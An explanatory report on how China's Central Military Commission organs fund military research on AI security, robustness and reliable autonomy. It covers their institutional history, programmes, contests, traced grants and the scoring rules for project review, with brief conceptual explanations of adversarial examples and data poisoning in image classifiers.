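# How China's Central Military Commission funds research on AI security and robustness

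## Who funds military research in China, and what counts as AI security research?

The Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Xi Jinping, commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Formally there are two commissions, one belonging to the Communist Party and one to the state, but they have the same members and work as a single institution. China also has a Ministry of National Defense, which deals with foreign militaries and has no command authority. Unlike the Pentagon, the ministry does not award military research grants, which come from organs of the CMC.

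Two of those organs matter most for early-stage research. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission steers defence science and frontier technology. Its Equipment Development Department (EDD) develops and buys military equipment. Both pay universities, institutes and companies to work on problems that no weapon programme has yet taken up. Some of those problems concern how to keep an AI model from being fooled or tampered with, and how to make autonomous machines dependable.

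### How one department became two organs

Until January 2016 both organs were parts of the General Armament Department, one of four general departments through which the CMC ran the PLA. The government had formed the department in 1998 from the military side of the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense. China's leaders created that commission in 1982 by merging several offices, and its joint staff of officers and civilians oversaw military research, production and purchasing. After the 1998 split, the civilian side kept the commission's name and answered to the State Council, China's cabinet.

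According to Xinhua's *The Ministry of National Defense press conference on Central Military Commission restructuring* (2016), Xi's reform of 2015–16 turned the four general departments into 15 agencies of the CMC's own, partly to combine overlapping functions. Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesman, explained the new structure to reporters on 11 January 2016.

Saunders, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Central Military Commission Reforms*, describe how the reform divided the armament department's work. The EDD took over research, testing, procurement and information systems, and a new army headquarters took over equipment for the ground forces. The department's Science and Technology Committee, which advised the leadership on weapons development and brought the armed forces together with the defence industry, became a commission directly under the CMC, with the same director, Lieutenant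 General Liu Guozhi. Cheung (2019), in *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, took this promotion as a sign that Xi was serious about higher-end science and technology, but called this and other early thoughts on the reform speculative.

*China's National Defense in the New Era*, the defence white paper that the State Council Information Office issued in July 2019, lists each organ's official duties in one line of a table at the back. The EDD is responsible for planning, research and development, testing, authentication, procurement management and building information systems. The Science and Technology Commission is responsible for the strategic management of defence science, organising and guiding "cutting-edge technological innovation", and integrating civilian and military technology.

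Research falls under both lines, and the table doesn't show where one ends and the other begins. In *China's Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Yatsuzuka (2021) suggests that the commission promotes the military use of new technologies while cooperating with the EDD. Yatsuzuka presents this as an inference from the commission's origins in the armament department.

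Observers have compared two different Chinese military bodies to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so the comparison is less helpful than it seems. Cheung (2023) notes the comparison for the Science and Technology Commission in *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*, testimony to a US congressional commission. Yatsuzuka reports it for the Military Science Research Steering Committee, which the CMC set up in 2017 to lead research at the military's own academies and universities. Yatsuzuka also suggests that the steering committee handles basic research and the Science and Technology Commission handles applied research. This is hard to reconcile with the Basic Strengthening Program, a military basic-research programme that Chinese sources attribute to the Science and Technology Commission. The steering committee's internal structure is not public, so how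 the two bodies divide the work remains a guess.

The EDD writes the national version of the Weapons and Equipment Development Strategy, a classified document that Cheung describes as the long-term rationale for China's armaments. The old armament department worked from a twenty-year strategy, a ten-year outline and five-year plans at the same time. Outsiders can sometimes read the research topics that the EDD advertises, but not the strategy behind them.

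The EDD's advertising is connected to military-civil fusion, Xi's policy of drawing civilian technology and talent into defence work. State arms makers alone could not supply everything the PLA wanted from fields such as AI, where private firms and civilian laboratories do much of the work. Yatsuzuka points out that the PLA has to tell these outsiders what it needs in order to involve them, and the EDD runs a public procurement website for this purpose.

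Military funding also comes from outside the two organs. The army, navy and other services run their own equipment programmes. A separate leading group, which China set up after US aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, oversees the most important strategic weapons. AI research for the services or for these weapons could therefore be funded by bodies other than the two organs.

### Three civilian funders that are easy to confuse with them

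In 2008, the civilian half of the 1998 split became the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. SASTIND manages the state-owned defence groups that build ships, aircraft, missiles and electronics. It is a government agency outside the military chain of command, but English-language accounts can easily confuse it with the CMC organs because its full name and subject are so similar to theirs.

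SASTIND is also a large funder. Cheung found that money for defence research came mainly from parts of the central government budget outside the official defence budget, most notably the allocation to SASTIND. The white paper, however, counts research and development among the "equipment expenses" inside the defence budget. Both can be right if the official defence budget covers only part of research spending. Either way, "Chinese defence research funding" includes much more than the two CMC organs spend.

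The National Natural Science Foundation of China is the main source of competitive grants for basic research at Chinese universities. Scientists propose projects and other scientists review them. The foundation's grants are ordinarily civilian, but it runs one joint fund, NSAF, with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. A researcher can also hold a foundation grant alongside a military one, so the foundation's name on a paper doesn't show whether the work has a military link.

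The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the National Key Research and Development Program, which funds larger, goal-directed projects. According to Cheung, the ministry requested proposals in early 2016, within weeks of the military reorganisation. The fields it covered followed a list of national priorities that included cyber security and robotics. This programme could therefore fund a Chinese project on, for example, the security of robot software without any involvement from the CMC.

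The abbreviation CSTC can refer to two different bodies. English writers often use it for the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Communist Party created in March 2023 to coordinate science policy across the whole country. The science ministry does that commission's office work. Cheung uses CSTC for the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which is seven years older. In Chinese, the military body is called 军委科技委, and the first two characters, short for "Military Commission", distinguish it from the Party's commission.

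### Pre-research and technology readiness

Pre-research (装备预研) is research done before the development of any specific weapon or system. For example, studying whether image-recognition software on drones in general could withstand deliberate deception is pre-research, while designing a particular drone is development. The results of pre-research may be useful for many later designs or for none.

Engineers measure the progress of such work with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA devised in the 1970s. At level 1, someone has observed a basic principle. By level 3, an experiment has shown that the idea can work. Levels 4 to 6 run from components working together in a laboratory to a prototype working in realistic conditions. At level 7, the prototype works in an operational setting. At level 8, the finished system passes its tests, and at level 9, it has worked in actual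 use.

A university group's method for making image recognition harder to fool would be at roughly level 3 if it worked on stored photographs, level 4 if it ran on a drone's own small processor on a laboratory bench, and level 6 if it flew on a prototype over a test range. The EDD's field fund pays for pre-research up to level 3, and its common technology projects cover levels 4 to 6. Most published machine-learning papers report experiments on stored data, so even a paper with clear military funding is weak evidence about what the military has in service.

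### What the AI research is about

The drone's camera feeds an image classifier, a program that gives each picture a label such as "truck" or "bus". During training, an algorithm adjusted the classifier's internal numbers, or weights, until the classifier labelled thousands of example photographs correctly. For a new picture, it computes a score for each label and returns the highest-scoring one.

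An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to cause a model to make an error. If *f*(*x*) is the label the model assigns to picture *x*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ*, of at most *ε* at any pixel, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*).

Simple arithmetic shows how a change too small to notice could make a classifier label a truck as a bus. In a toy example with invented numbers, a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The lead of "truck" over "bus" is a weighted sum of those pixels, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. For this picture, "truck" leads by 0.8. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each positively weighted pixel by 0.01 and brightens each negatively weighted one by 0.01. Each change cuts the lead by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 together cut it by 1, to −0.2, and the label becomes "bus". Random changes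 of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the lead by about 0.01.

Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over small changes they behave enough like one for the trick to work. Attackers don't always need the weights, because an alteration that fools one model often fools others that do the same job. They don't need access to the camera's data either, since a printed pattern on the truck's roof can have the same effect. But it is much harder to make a pattern that keeps working as the angle, distance and light change.

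Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the examples the model learns from. One form plants a backdoor. For example, an attacker might add a few hundred training photographs of trucks with a small yellow square on the roof, all labelled "bus". The trained classifier identifies ordinary trucks correctly and goes wrong only when the square appears. Ordinary accuracy tests contain no yellow squares, so the model passes them. Much of the research on backdoors is about finding such a trigger without knowing what it looks like.

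Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are altered, degraded or unfamiliar. An enemy may cause such inputs, but so may fog, a dirty lens or a type of truck that was missing from the training photographs. Engineers test an image classifier's robustness by feeding it blurred, snowy or deliberately manipulated pictures and counting its errors. A model that withstands every attack the testers tried may still fail against a new one.

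Formal verification aims for a guarantee instead. In the toy classifier, if no pixel changes by more than *ε*, the lead can shift by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × *ε*, or 100*ε*. The lead is 0.8, so no alteration smaller than 0.008 per pixel, known or unknown, can change the label. For a real network, the same calculation has to be carried through millions of weights, layer by layer. This takes a lot of computation, and the guaranteed range is often too small to be useful. The guarantee also covers only the kind of change assumed in the proof, so it doesn't cover a tarpaulin over the truck.

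AI security is the protection of models and their data against deception, poisoning, theft and tampering. It partly overlaps with robustness. A model that loses accuracy in fog has a robustness problem but not a security problem, and theft is a security problem even when the stolen model is perfectly robust. AI security also differs from using AI for security. Using machine learning to detect computer viruses is ordinary cyber security, unless researchers study whether a virus writer could fool the program.

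Reliable autonomy is the ability of a whole machine to behave as specified without constant human direction, including under attack or in new conditions. If a drone chooses its own route, a classification error can send it the wrong way. The drone can also fail when its classifier works perfectly, for instance because jamming has cut its radio link and corrupted its position data. Researchers in this area develop monitors that detect when conditions have left the range the designers planned for, and fallback behaviour for when that happens. This work overlaps somewhat with the English-language literature on AI safety, but much of that literature is about whether a highly capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. Research on reliable autonomy has more modest aims, such as making a drone return to base when its link drops.

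### Two Chinese words that mislead

Two Chinese terms complicate searches for this research. The first is 安全 (*anquan*), which means both "safety" and "security". A project on 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*") might aim to protect a model from saboteurs, prevent accidents, or both, so translating *anquan* as just one of these English words adds a distinction that the Chinese term doesn't make.

对抗 (*duikang*) is even more ambiguous. It means "adversarial" in 对抗样本, the standard term for adversarial examples. But 电子对抗 means electronic warfare, the jamming and deceiving of radars and radios, which the PLA practised long before attacks on neural networks existed. The word also appears in the Chinese name for generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing synthetic images by training two networks against each other, which often has no connection with security.

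Counting documents that contain both "intelligent" and 对抗 also picks up a good deal of ordinary military research. For example, a project on 无人机集群对抗, drone swarms fighting other drone swarms, may use a great deal of AI without addressing whether that AI can be fooled. Searching only for 安全 misses projects that use 鲁棒性 ("robustness") or 可信 ("trustworthy") instead. The only dependable method is to read each topic and classify it as AI security if the thing being attacked or protected is a model or its data.

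## What programmes does the Science and Technology Commission run?

Most public information about the Science and Technology Commission's programmes comes from people and organisations around it, such as university research offices announcing grants to their staff, researchers listing past projects on their web pages, and city governments describing new military offices. These documents point to three lines of funding: the Basic Strengthening Program, a set of rapid response teams, and the Innovation Special Zone. AI appears in all three, but AI security, meaning attacking or protecting a model, is much harder to find, partly because most of the research topics are not public.

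### The Basic Strengthening Program

The Basic Strengthening Program (基础加强计划) pays for basic research that might one day have military uses. Researchers often call it the 173 programme, possibly because it began in March 2017. China's best-known civilian research programmes, 863 and 973, were numbered this way after their founding dates, March 1986 and March 1997. The 2017 date is a guess based only on the name, but it is consistent with the CMC having created the commission in January 2016.

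Nanchang Hangkong University, in Jiangxi province, described one part of the programme, the Technical Field Fund (技术领域基金), in a 2022 guide to funding opportunities for its staff, *各类科技项目信息指南*. According to the guide, the fund supports exploratory work on new principles, concepts, methods and technologies, and mainly backs project leaders up to the age of 45. A "key" project receives 2–3 million yuan (about $300,000–450,000 at the time) and a "general" project receives less than 1 million yuan. Both can last up to three years. Spread over three years, the largest grant comes to about 1 million yuan a year, which might pay for a few graduate students, their computers and some experiments.

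The round that the university described had 403 research topics in three classes. Class A had 295 topics in 28 fields, class B had 89 topics in 14 fields, and the public class had 19 topics. The university doesn't explain the letters, but classes A and B were presumably restricted, since public topics had their own class. If so, fewer than one topic in twenty was open to people without access to restricted material.

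The first field the university names is 军事智能, which means AI for military use. (It can be translated literally as "military intelligence", but the word for intelligence in the spying sense is 情报.) The other fields include target detection, advanced computing and software, network information, and simulation and evaluation. A project on making a drone's image classifier harder to fool could fit in several of these. The university lists only fields, not topics, so we can't tell from its list whether the fund was paying for such work in 2022.

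Even the 19 public topics may have been hard for an outsider to see. The same list gives the address of the EDD's procurement website for the EDD's pre-research programmes. It gives no address for the Technical Field Fund, only a note that the university's research office will forward the topics. "Public" here seems to mean unclassified, not necessarily advertised to everyone. A company or a foreign reader would depend on some university reposting the document.

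The university's entry for the Technical Field Fund also appears to mix up two programmes. It begins by describing a rapid response group that the Science and Technology Commission formed, which takes applications all year and seeks fast commercial solutions. This doesn't fit a fund for exploratory research lasting up to three years. The entry attributes only the response group to the commission by name, so its support for the usual view that the commission also runs the 173 programme is indirect. The amounts and topic counts are specific enough that the compiler probably copied them from the fund's own guide.

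Two other funders have schemes with very similar names. The EDD has its own field fund (领域基金) for applied basic research, and the two titles differ only by the word "technical". SASTIND, the civilian agency that manages the state-owned defence industry, issued a guide to universities and research institutes in July 2018. The guide, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated as *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry*, covers basic research and frontier technology, including machine learning. CSET regards it as unusually specific about AI for a public document. It is good evidence of what the PLA wanted in 2018, but the commission did not provide the funding.

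### The rapid response teams

In 2018 the Science and Technology Commission set up its first National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Rapid Response Team (国防科技创新快速响应小组) in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics and drone industries. Teams in Chongqing and Dalian followed. Unlike the 173 programme, the teams look for technology that companies have already developed, or nearly developed, and try to get it into military use within a year.

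*Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics*, a conference paper for the Naval Postgraduate School by the US consultant Emily de La Bruyère (2021), gives the best account of these teams. According to a description by Shenzhen's military-civil fusion office, which the paper cites, a team has three tasks. It watches commercial technology for possible military uses, partly through monthly field visits. It publishes military needs and asks companies for quick solutions. It also stages demonstrations where officers, inventors and investors can meet.

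De La Bruyère collected 57 requests that the teams issued between April 2018 and April 2020. Of these, 36 gave companies between 6 and 12 months to deliver, and 18 had no deadline. The other three were for the Covid-19 pandemic and had deadlines of 5 to 30 days. One of them was for a drone for emergencies in infected areas, due in five days. The teams also issued requests faster over time, with 37 of the 57 coming in the first four months of 2020. De La Bruyère gives no contract values, but describes the programme as small in funding, staff and number of projects.

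Some of the requests gave preference to Chinese materials, equipment and systems. Many were for parts, such as a hydraulic controller, a deep-water motor and a solder paste. Nine requests concerned drones and three concerned unmanned underwater vehicles, and about as many again were for sensors and networks that such machines could use. Several involved AI, including requests for recognising ships in video, identifying people in the dark, and having a drone recognise and track a target.

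None of the 57 titles mentions fooling an AI model or protecting one. The nearest is a March 2020 request for "link takeover", which means seizing the radio link of a small drone over a city. This targets the drone's communications, not its model. A few requests relate to reliable autonomy. In one, companies had eight months to develop a way for drones to avoid obstacles quickly. Another was for navigation methods that would let divers and underwater robots move in formation.

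De La Bruyère also found few requests for advanced algorithms and offers three possible reasons. The military may keep such work more secret, the work may take longer than a year, or the military may care about it less. The second reason is persuasive for AI security. By 2020, academic researchers had been proposing defences against adversarial examples for years and others kept breaking them, so a company could hardly promise a working defence in 12 months. The first reason may be just as important, but we can't test it using public requests. The list is also more than six years old, and the teams' interests may have changed.

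The teams also held at least six contests, which show their interest in AI more clearly. The table is based on de La Bruyère's list.

| Date | Contest | Organisers besides the teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Exoskeleton sprint | None listed | Develop exoskeletons over three years, in 12-month stages |
| April 2019 | Satellite image processing | A university, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and space companies | Write algorithms that could process large numbers of images in orbit |
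| December 2019 | Ground target recognition | Innovation Special Zone experts and two Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes | Find and identify targets in video of complex city scenes |
| January 2020 | Ground Sentinel | Innovation Special Zone experts | Detect threats in surveillance video |
| January 2020 | Unlimited Smart Communication | Innovation Special Zone experts, an army institute, arms-industry institutes, a university and local bodies | Keep a broadband network working across buildings, streets and underground passages |
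| January 2020 | Drone docking | Innovation Special Zone experts, state defence companies, universities and others | Dock drones in mid-air despite disturbed airflow |

Ground Sentinel is the only one whose description mentions "AI security", in de La Bruyère's translation. Entrants had to recognise faces, suspicious objects and dangerous behaviour in a city centre, which had nothing to do with protecting AI. The organisers favoured applicants who had already worked for national ministries or provincial security systems.

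The target-recognition contest of December 2019 is more relevant to AI security and robustness. Its organisers compared algorithms on video from real surroundings, where clutter, shadows and partly hidden objects make classification harder. This tested robustness to ordinary conditions, but the description does not mention any attempt by an opponent to deceive the algorithms. An algorithm that does well on cluttered video can still fail against a pattern designed to fool it. The docking contest also tested dependability under ordinary conditions, since the drones had to hold a precise course in disturbed air and avoid collisions.

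### The Innovation Special Zone

The National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone (国防科技创新特区) is a funding channel, not a place. Its name recalls the special economic zones, such as Shenzhen, where China relaxed its economic rules from 1980, and suggests that the usual procedures of defence research don't apply. Researchers also call it 163. If that number gives the year and month of its founding, as 863 and 973 do for those programmes, the Special Zone dates from March 2016, two months after the commission was founded.

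Writers generally attribute the Special Zone to the Science and Technology Commission. The contests are consistent with this, since an expert group from the Special Zone helped to run four of the six, alongside teams that the commission had set up. These four contests are also the strongest evidence of what the Special Zone does. They show that by December 2019 it had a standing group of experts who worked with universities, arms makers and the army, and that it was interested in image recognition and autonomous flight.

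The contests don't show how the Special Zone awards ordinary grants, who can apply for them, how large they are, or whether its experts choose projects or only advise. Contests have to be publicised to attract entrants, so they may be quite unlike the rest of the Special Zone's portfolio. If the Special Zone funds research on deceiving an enemy's AI, it would be unlikely to reveal this through a public contest.

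### Support for young scientists

The Technical Field Fund's age limit makes it partly a scheme for young researchers. A 35-year-old scientist who would struggle to win a large defence contract against senior professors competes there mostly with people of a similar age. The fund also helps the commission bring university researchers into defence work early in their careers.

Awards to scientists and their teams are harder to trace, because even favourable press coverage can omit the awards' names. In October 2024 the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2024) praised a group of gyroscope researchers, most of them about 30, at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The reporters wrote that the university's laser gyroscopes are a core part of the navigation systems on Chinese warships, and described the group's work on a smaller and cheaper type. But they identified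 an award that the wider team had just won only as "a certain talent award" (某人才奖).

The award had no apparent connection with AI, and the article doesn't say who gave it, so it can't count as a commission award. The article shows that the Chinese press may describe a military technology in detail but withhold the name of a prize. A list of known prizewinners would therefore be a poor guide to which young AI researchers the military supports.

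### Following one grant

Staff pages at China University of Mining and Technology, a civilian university in Jiangsu province, give partial details of a commission grant to a researcher in the School of Electrical Engineering. The project began on 1 November 2022, received approval on 21 November, and was due to finish at the end of 2024. The page lists the commission as the funder and classes the work as applied research, but shows a row of asterisks in place of the title. It also labels the grant a "GF" project, using the initials of *guofang*, "national defence".

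On 12 December 2025, a year after the original project was due to finish, the same researcher received approval for a "leftover-funds project" (结余项目), according to another page at China University of Mining and Technology. The new project's title is the old project's number with a "Y" on the end, and it is due to run until August 2027. The approval implies that the original work ended without using up its budget. It also suggests that the commission, or the university on its behalf, was satisfied enough to let the researcher keep the rest, although the page contains no final assessment.

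Much of the grant's history is missing from these pages:

- **Guide.** The pages don't identify the topic that the researcher applied under. They don't name the programme either, so the grant may or may not have come from the 173 programme. Its 26 months would fit within the Technical Field Fund's limit, but the label "applied research" fits that fund less well.
- **Application and review.** There is an approval date, but nothing about rival bids, reviewers or the criteria they used.
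- **Contract.** The start and finish dates are public. The amount, the promised results and the secrecy terms are not.
- **Final assessment.** The leftover-funds project is the only sign that one took place.

The project numbers appear to come from the university's own register rather than from the commission, so an outsider couldn't use them to find the same grant in a military document or a paper's funding acknowledgement. Two commission-funded projects in different schools, approved 11 days apart in December 2025, have numbers that are close together, 2025-15918 and 2025-15949.

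The grant's title is hidden, so it may have nothing to do with AI. Another of the university's projects, which ran from June 2020 to June 2022 in the School of Information and Control Engineering, has a partly hidden title. It appears on the page at China University of Mining and Technology as "intelligent" (智能), six asterisks and "technology". The missing words could be about recognising targets, coordinating robots, defending a neural network or something else. The university classed this project as basic research, which is another reason to doubt Yatsuzuka's suggestion that the commission handles applied research and leaves basic research to the CMC's steering committee.

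Project 2025-15918 is also the most recent of these grants. According to China University of Mining and Technology, it began on 1 December 2025 and was due to finish on 30 November 2026. It is applied research, again in the School of Information and Control Engineering, and asterisks replace its entire title. Together with the leftover-funds project, it shows commission-funded work continuing into China's 2026–2030 plan period. Both projects were approved before that period began, so they are not evidence of the topics in any new guide.

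### Is the commission China's DARPA?

The Science and Technology Commission is still often compared to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, which has no laboratories of its own and pays companies and universities to work on ideas that the armed services might consider too uncertain. Kim (2026), a lawyer, titles one chapter of the self-published book *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC* "The Reality and Limits of China's Answer to DARPA".

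Some of the earlier comparisons with DARPA were about the CMC's steering committee for military research, which a documentary on Chinese state television revealed in July 2017. Tomkins (2017) relayed the suggestion that this committee resembled DARPA in *China military setting up technology research agency*, a report for the news agency UPI. IBTimes UK's *China sets up sophisticated military research body to rival Pentagon's Darpa* described the committee's work as developing weapons such as electromagnetic cannons and stealth aircraft. Both reports came out more than a year after the CMC created the Science and Technology Commission, but they are about the committee, so they aren't evidence of the commission's methods.

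The commission resembles DARPA in some important ways. Both are interested in frontier technology and rely on outsiders to do the research. The commission's money reaches civilian universities, and its response teams invite private companies to compete. Both organisations also run similar contests. DARPA's races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s drew in university teams that had never worked for the military, and the commission's contests in drone docking and image recognition could do the same in China.

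The commission's official duties go well beyond DARPA's job of running research programmes. Its organisation reflects this. Besides a general office, it has one bureau for innovation and another for strategy, and only the innovation bureau sounds much like DARPA.

The Science and Technology Commission's known funding lines resemble other American programmes more closely than they resemble DARPA's. De La Bruyère compares the rapid response teams to the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helps the armed forces buy commercial technology quickly. The Technical Field Fund has an age limit and spreads modest three-year grants over hundreds of topics, much like the schemes through which the US armed services support early-career academics. A typical DARPA programme instead pays several teams to pursue one ambitious goal, under a manager who can stop funding those that fall behind. The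 Special Zone may work this way, but the contests don't provide enough evidence to tell.

Outsiders can't check whether the Science and Technology Commission shares DARPA's most distinctive features. DARPA hires its programme managers for a few years at a time, often from universities and companies, and gives them unusual freedom to choose and end projects. The commission's leaders are publicly known. Liu Guozhi, its first director, held the post until 2021, and Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe succeeded him. But the published documents don't show who manages individual projects, how much freedom those managers have, or how often they cancel failing work.

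DARPA is more open than the commission, especially about AI security. In 2019 it publicly announced the goals of Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a programme devoted to defending machine-learning models against attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned data. The commission could have a programme with the same aim among the 384 topics in classes A and B of the 2022 round, but readers of the public documents would not know.

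## How does the Equipment Development Department choose and pay for projects?

The EDD's awards process is easier to follow than the Science and Technology Commission's, because Fuzhou University's website has a copy of one set of the EDD's review rules. The EDD's research and procurement bureau (2017) issued them on 7 April 2017 as *“十三五”装备预研共用技术和领域基金项目立项评审工作规范* and attached the reviewers' score sheets. The rules cover two funding lines, common technology projects and the field fund. Evidence on the other lines comes mostly from application forms and summaries that universities wrote for their own staff.

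### The funding lines

Common technology projects (共用技术) tackle engineering problems that many kinds of equipment share. The field fund (领域基金) supports earlier-stage work, up to readiness level 3, and divides its grants into "key" and "general" projects.

Hebei University has posted a readiness scale for military pre-research, *装备预先研究技术成熟度评价标准*. The scale lists several conditions for each level, and a technology must meet all of a level's conditions to be rated at that level.

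None of those conditions involves an opponent. A drone's image classifier could therefore reach level 6 by working despite vibration, haze and a small onboard processor, even if no tester had tried to deceive it. Whether testers try to deceive it depends on the topic the EDD advertises and the test plan the team proposes.

A joint fund with the Ministry of Education (教育部联合基金) is aimed at universities. Southwest Jiaotong University has posted an undated application form for the fund's key projects, *装备预研教育部联合基金（重点）申请书*. Each project gets 5 million yuan over three years, about twice as much as a key project in the Technical Field Fund of the 173 programme. On the form, applicants have to analyse the military need for their work, list results that an assessor can check, and mark the application "secret", the lowest of China's three levels of classification. If the fund supports work on AI security,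 even the proposals are likely to be classified.

The EDD also supports research through defence key laboratories, which invite outsiders to work on topics in each laboratory's speciality. The 2017 rules don't cover these grants, so the laboratories may choose projects differently.

Whereas the military uses all these lines to find someone to solve a particular problem, it uses the Huiyan scheme (慧眼行动, roughly "Operation Discerning Eye") to find military uses for existing inventions. According to the 2022 guide for staff at Nanchang Hangkong University, the scheme searches local universities, Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes, private firms and other organisations for promising work. The inventors must already have shown that the basic principle is feasible, and the invention must not have been through an earlier competition for military equipment research.

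In 2022 Huiyan had two categories. The usual limit was 2 million yuan over at most two years for inventions that needed further development, and 10 million yuan for more mature ones that might enter military use within one or two years. *“慧眼行动”创新成果转化应用项目申报书* (2023), an application form that Zhejiang University of Technology posted, offers the categories "frontier scan" and "rapid application". Applicants use it to report results they already have, not results they expect, and the conditions under which they tested them. A company that already sells a tool for detecting poisoned training data could apply to Huiyan without waiting for the EDD to advertise a topic on data poisoning.

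Nanchang Hangkong University's guide also describes "rapid support" grants for original, high-risk ideas. The military advertises these grants on the same website as Huiyan. The first grant, of 200,000–500,000 yuan, is mainly for researchers under 40, who have 6 to 12 months to show that an idea could work. The second, of 1–2 million yuan over one or two years, is mainly for those under 45 and pays for solving the main technical problems. Researchers whose work is advanced enough can apply for the second grant directly. The first grant would be enough to test a new defence on stored images, but probably not to build and fly anything.

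### The procurement website

The EDD's main public channel for calls is the military procurement website weain.mil.cn, which its predecessor, the General Armament Department, launched on 4 January 2015. According to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*, the site was meant to help private companies enter the defence market and to publish new procurement information on the first working day of every January and July.

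Research projects first appeared on the site in the summer of 2016. People's Daily Online's *China releases weaponry research project information* (2016) reported more than 800 of them, with total funding of 3.7 billion yuan ($557 million), an average of at most about 4.6 million yuan each. The EDD's procurement bureau and the armament departments of the army and navy released the projects together, so the total doesn't show how much of the money was the EDD's. By then, the site had more than 9,000 companies and institutions as users. In March 2017, the defence patent office also used it to share technology with outside users, publishing 2,346 declassified patents.

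Only part of a call goes online. 全军武器装备采购信息网's *海军发布2017年装备预研创新项目指南* (2017) announced the navy's 2017 pre-research call, which had 31 public items and 38 classified ones. Anyone could read the public items online, but to see the classified ones, bidders needed the right clearance and had to visit a consultation point in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenyang, Shenzhen, Chongqing or Xi'an. The navy refused responses from foreign-controlled organisations and from any whose legal representative was not a Chinese citizen.

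An entry in a guide is more like a short specification than an open call for ideas. The first entry in *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, a list of public items from 2022, sets the technical targets, the deliverables, a readiness level of 5, a budget cap of 2 million yuan, a period of 24 months and a limit of one winner. Researchers therefore apply after the most important choices about what to study have been made.

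### How the 2017 rules pick a winner

Applicants hand in their proposals in person. Officials then check the paperwork and reject any proposal that is incomplete, doesn't match the number and title of an advertised topic, or asks for more than the cap. Only applicants for classified topics need a secrecy qualification.

For each topic, the EDD assembles 9 to 13 experts. At most half come from its standing specialist groups, and it draws the others at random from a database. Seven of them read every proposal on the topic without knowing who wrote it. A proposal fails if a reviewer reports that it reveals its authors and officials confirm this.

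Each reviewer gives a mark out of 90. The EDD drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the other five. A proposal needs at least 55, but the ranking usually matters more than the pass mark. For general field-fund projects, the top-ranked proposals win at this stage. For common technology projects and key field-fund projects, up to twice as many proposals as there are places go forward to a panel meeting.

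The two lines use different score sheets for the blind review:

| What reviewers score | Common technology | Field fund |
|---|---|---|
| Research goals | 5 | 5 |
| Research plan and feasibility | 25 | 25 |
| Innovation | 25 | 30 |
| Contribution to basic theory | – | 20 |
| Technical indicators | 10 | – |
| Schedule | 5 | – |
| Results and how to test them | 10 | 5 |
| Military application | 10 | 5 |
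| **Total** | **90** | **90** |

In the field fund, innovation and basic theory make up 50 of the 90 points. Military application makes up only 5, and even a proposal with no obvious military use can get 2 of those. The EDD already considered military use when it chose the topic, and a proposal outside the technical field gets zero overall. Once a topic is on the list, an applicant gains far more from a new theoretical result than from a persuasive account of how the PLA might use it.

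Common technology reviewers give 10 points for military application and none specifically for theory. They also give a total of 25 points for technical indicators, the schedule, and results and how to test them, while field fund reviewers give 5 for results and testing. This fits the common technology line's purpose, since a team at level 5 or 6 is supposed to deliver something that meets a specification.

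At the panel meeting, applicants present their project and answer questions from the full panel of experts. The panel uses nearly the same score sheet, with 10 more points for the team and its facilities, for a total of 100. The EDD again drops the highest and lowest marks. A proposal fails if it scores below 60 or more than 20 points below the top-scoring proposal.

The panel is only partly a second opinion, because the seven blind reviewers come from the same group of experts. On a panel of nine, most members could already have marked the anonymous version. Applicants have some protection against a biased panel because they see the list of experts beforehand and can object to up to three, but the experts themselves decide whether to accept the objection.

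After the meeting, officials adjust the scores. A private firm gains 5 points. Any bidder gains 1 point for every 5% its price is below the cap, up to 4 points. A team loses 5 points if someone other than the lead applicant presents the project without permission.

### An invented example

Suppose the EDD advertises a common technology project on making drone image recognition harder to fool. It will fund one applicant, with up to 2 million yuan. A university, a private firm and a state institute apply. The names and scores in this example are made up.

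In the blind review, the university averages 75 and the institute 68. The firm's seven marks are 40, 66, 69, 70, 71, 74 and 78. The EDD drops the 40 and the 78, which leaves the firm with an average of 70, so the firm and the university go to the panel meeting and the institute is eliminated. If the EDD had averaged all seven marks, one hostile reviewer would have pulled the firm down to about 67 and into third place.

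The panel then gives the university 82 points and the firm 76. The university asked for the full 2 million yuan, so it gets no bonus. The firm asked for 1.8 million, which is 10% below the cap, so it gets 2 more points. It gets another 5 for being private and wins 83 to 82.

The university could have won by asking for less money. At 1.9 million yuan, it would have gained one point and tied with the firm, and the innovation score would have decided the winner. At 1.8 million, it would have won by 84 to 83. However, the price bonus is capped at 4 points, which is less than the firm received for being private.

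A private firm gets no bonus in the blind review, so it must reach the top two on the quality of its proposal before the bonuses can help it at the panel meeting. The general field-fund competition has no panel meeting, so private firms get no bonus there.

### How the winner gets paid

A project's price depends on the cap in the guide and the winner's bid. If only one organisation applies and passes the panel, its price has faced no competition, so the EDD reviews its cost estimate separately. The bureau then posts the names of the successful candidates for seven days through the same channel as the call.

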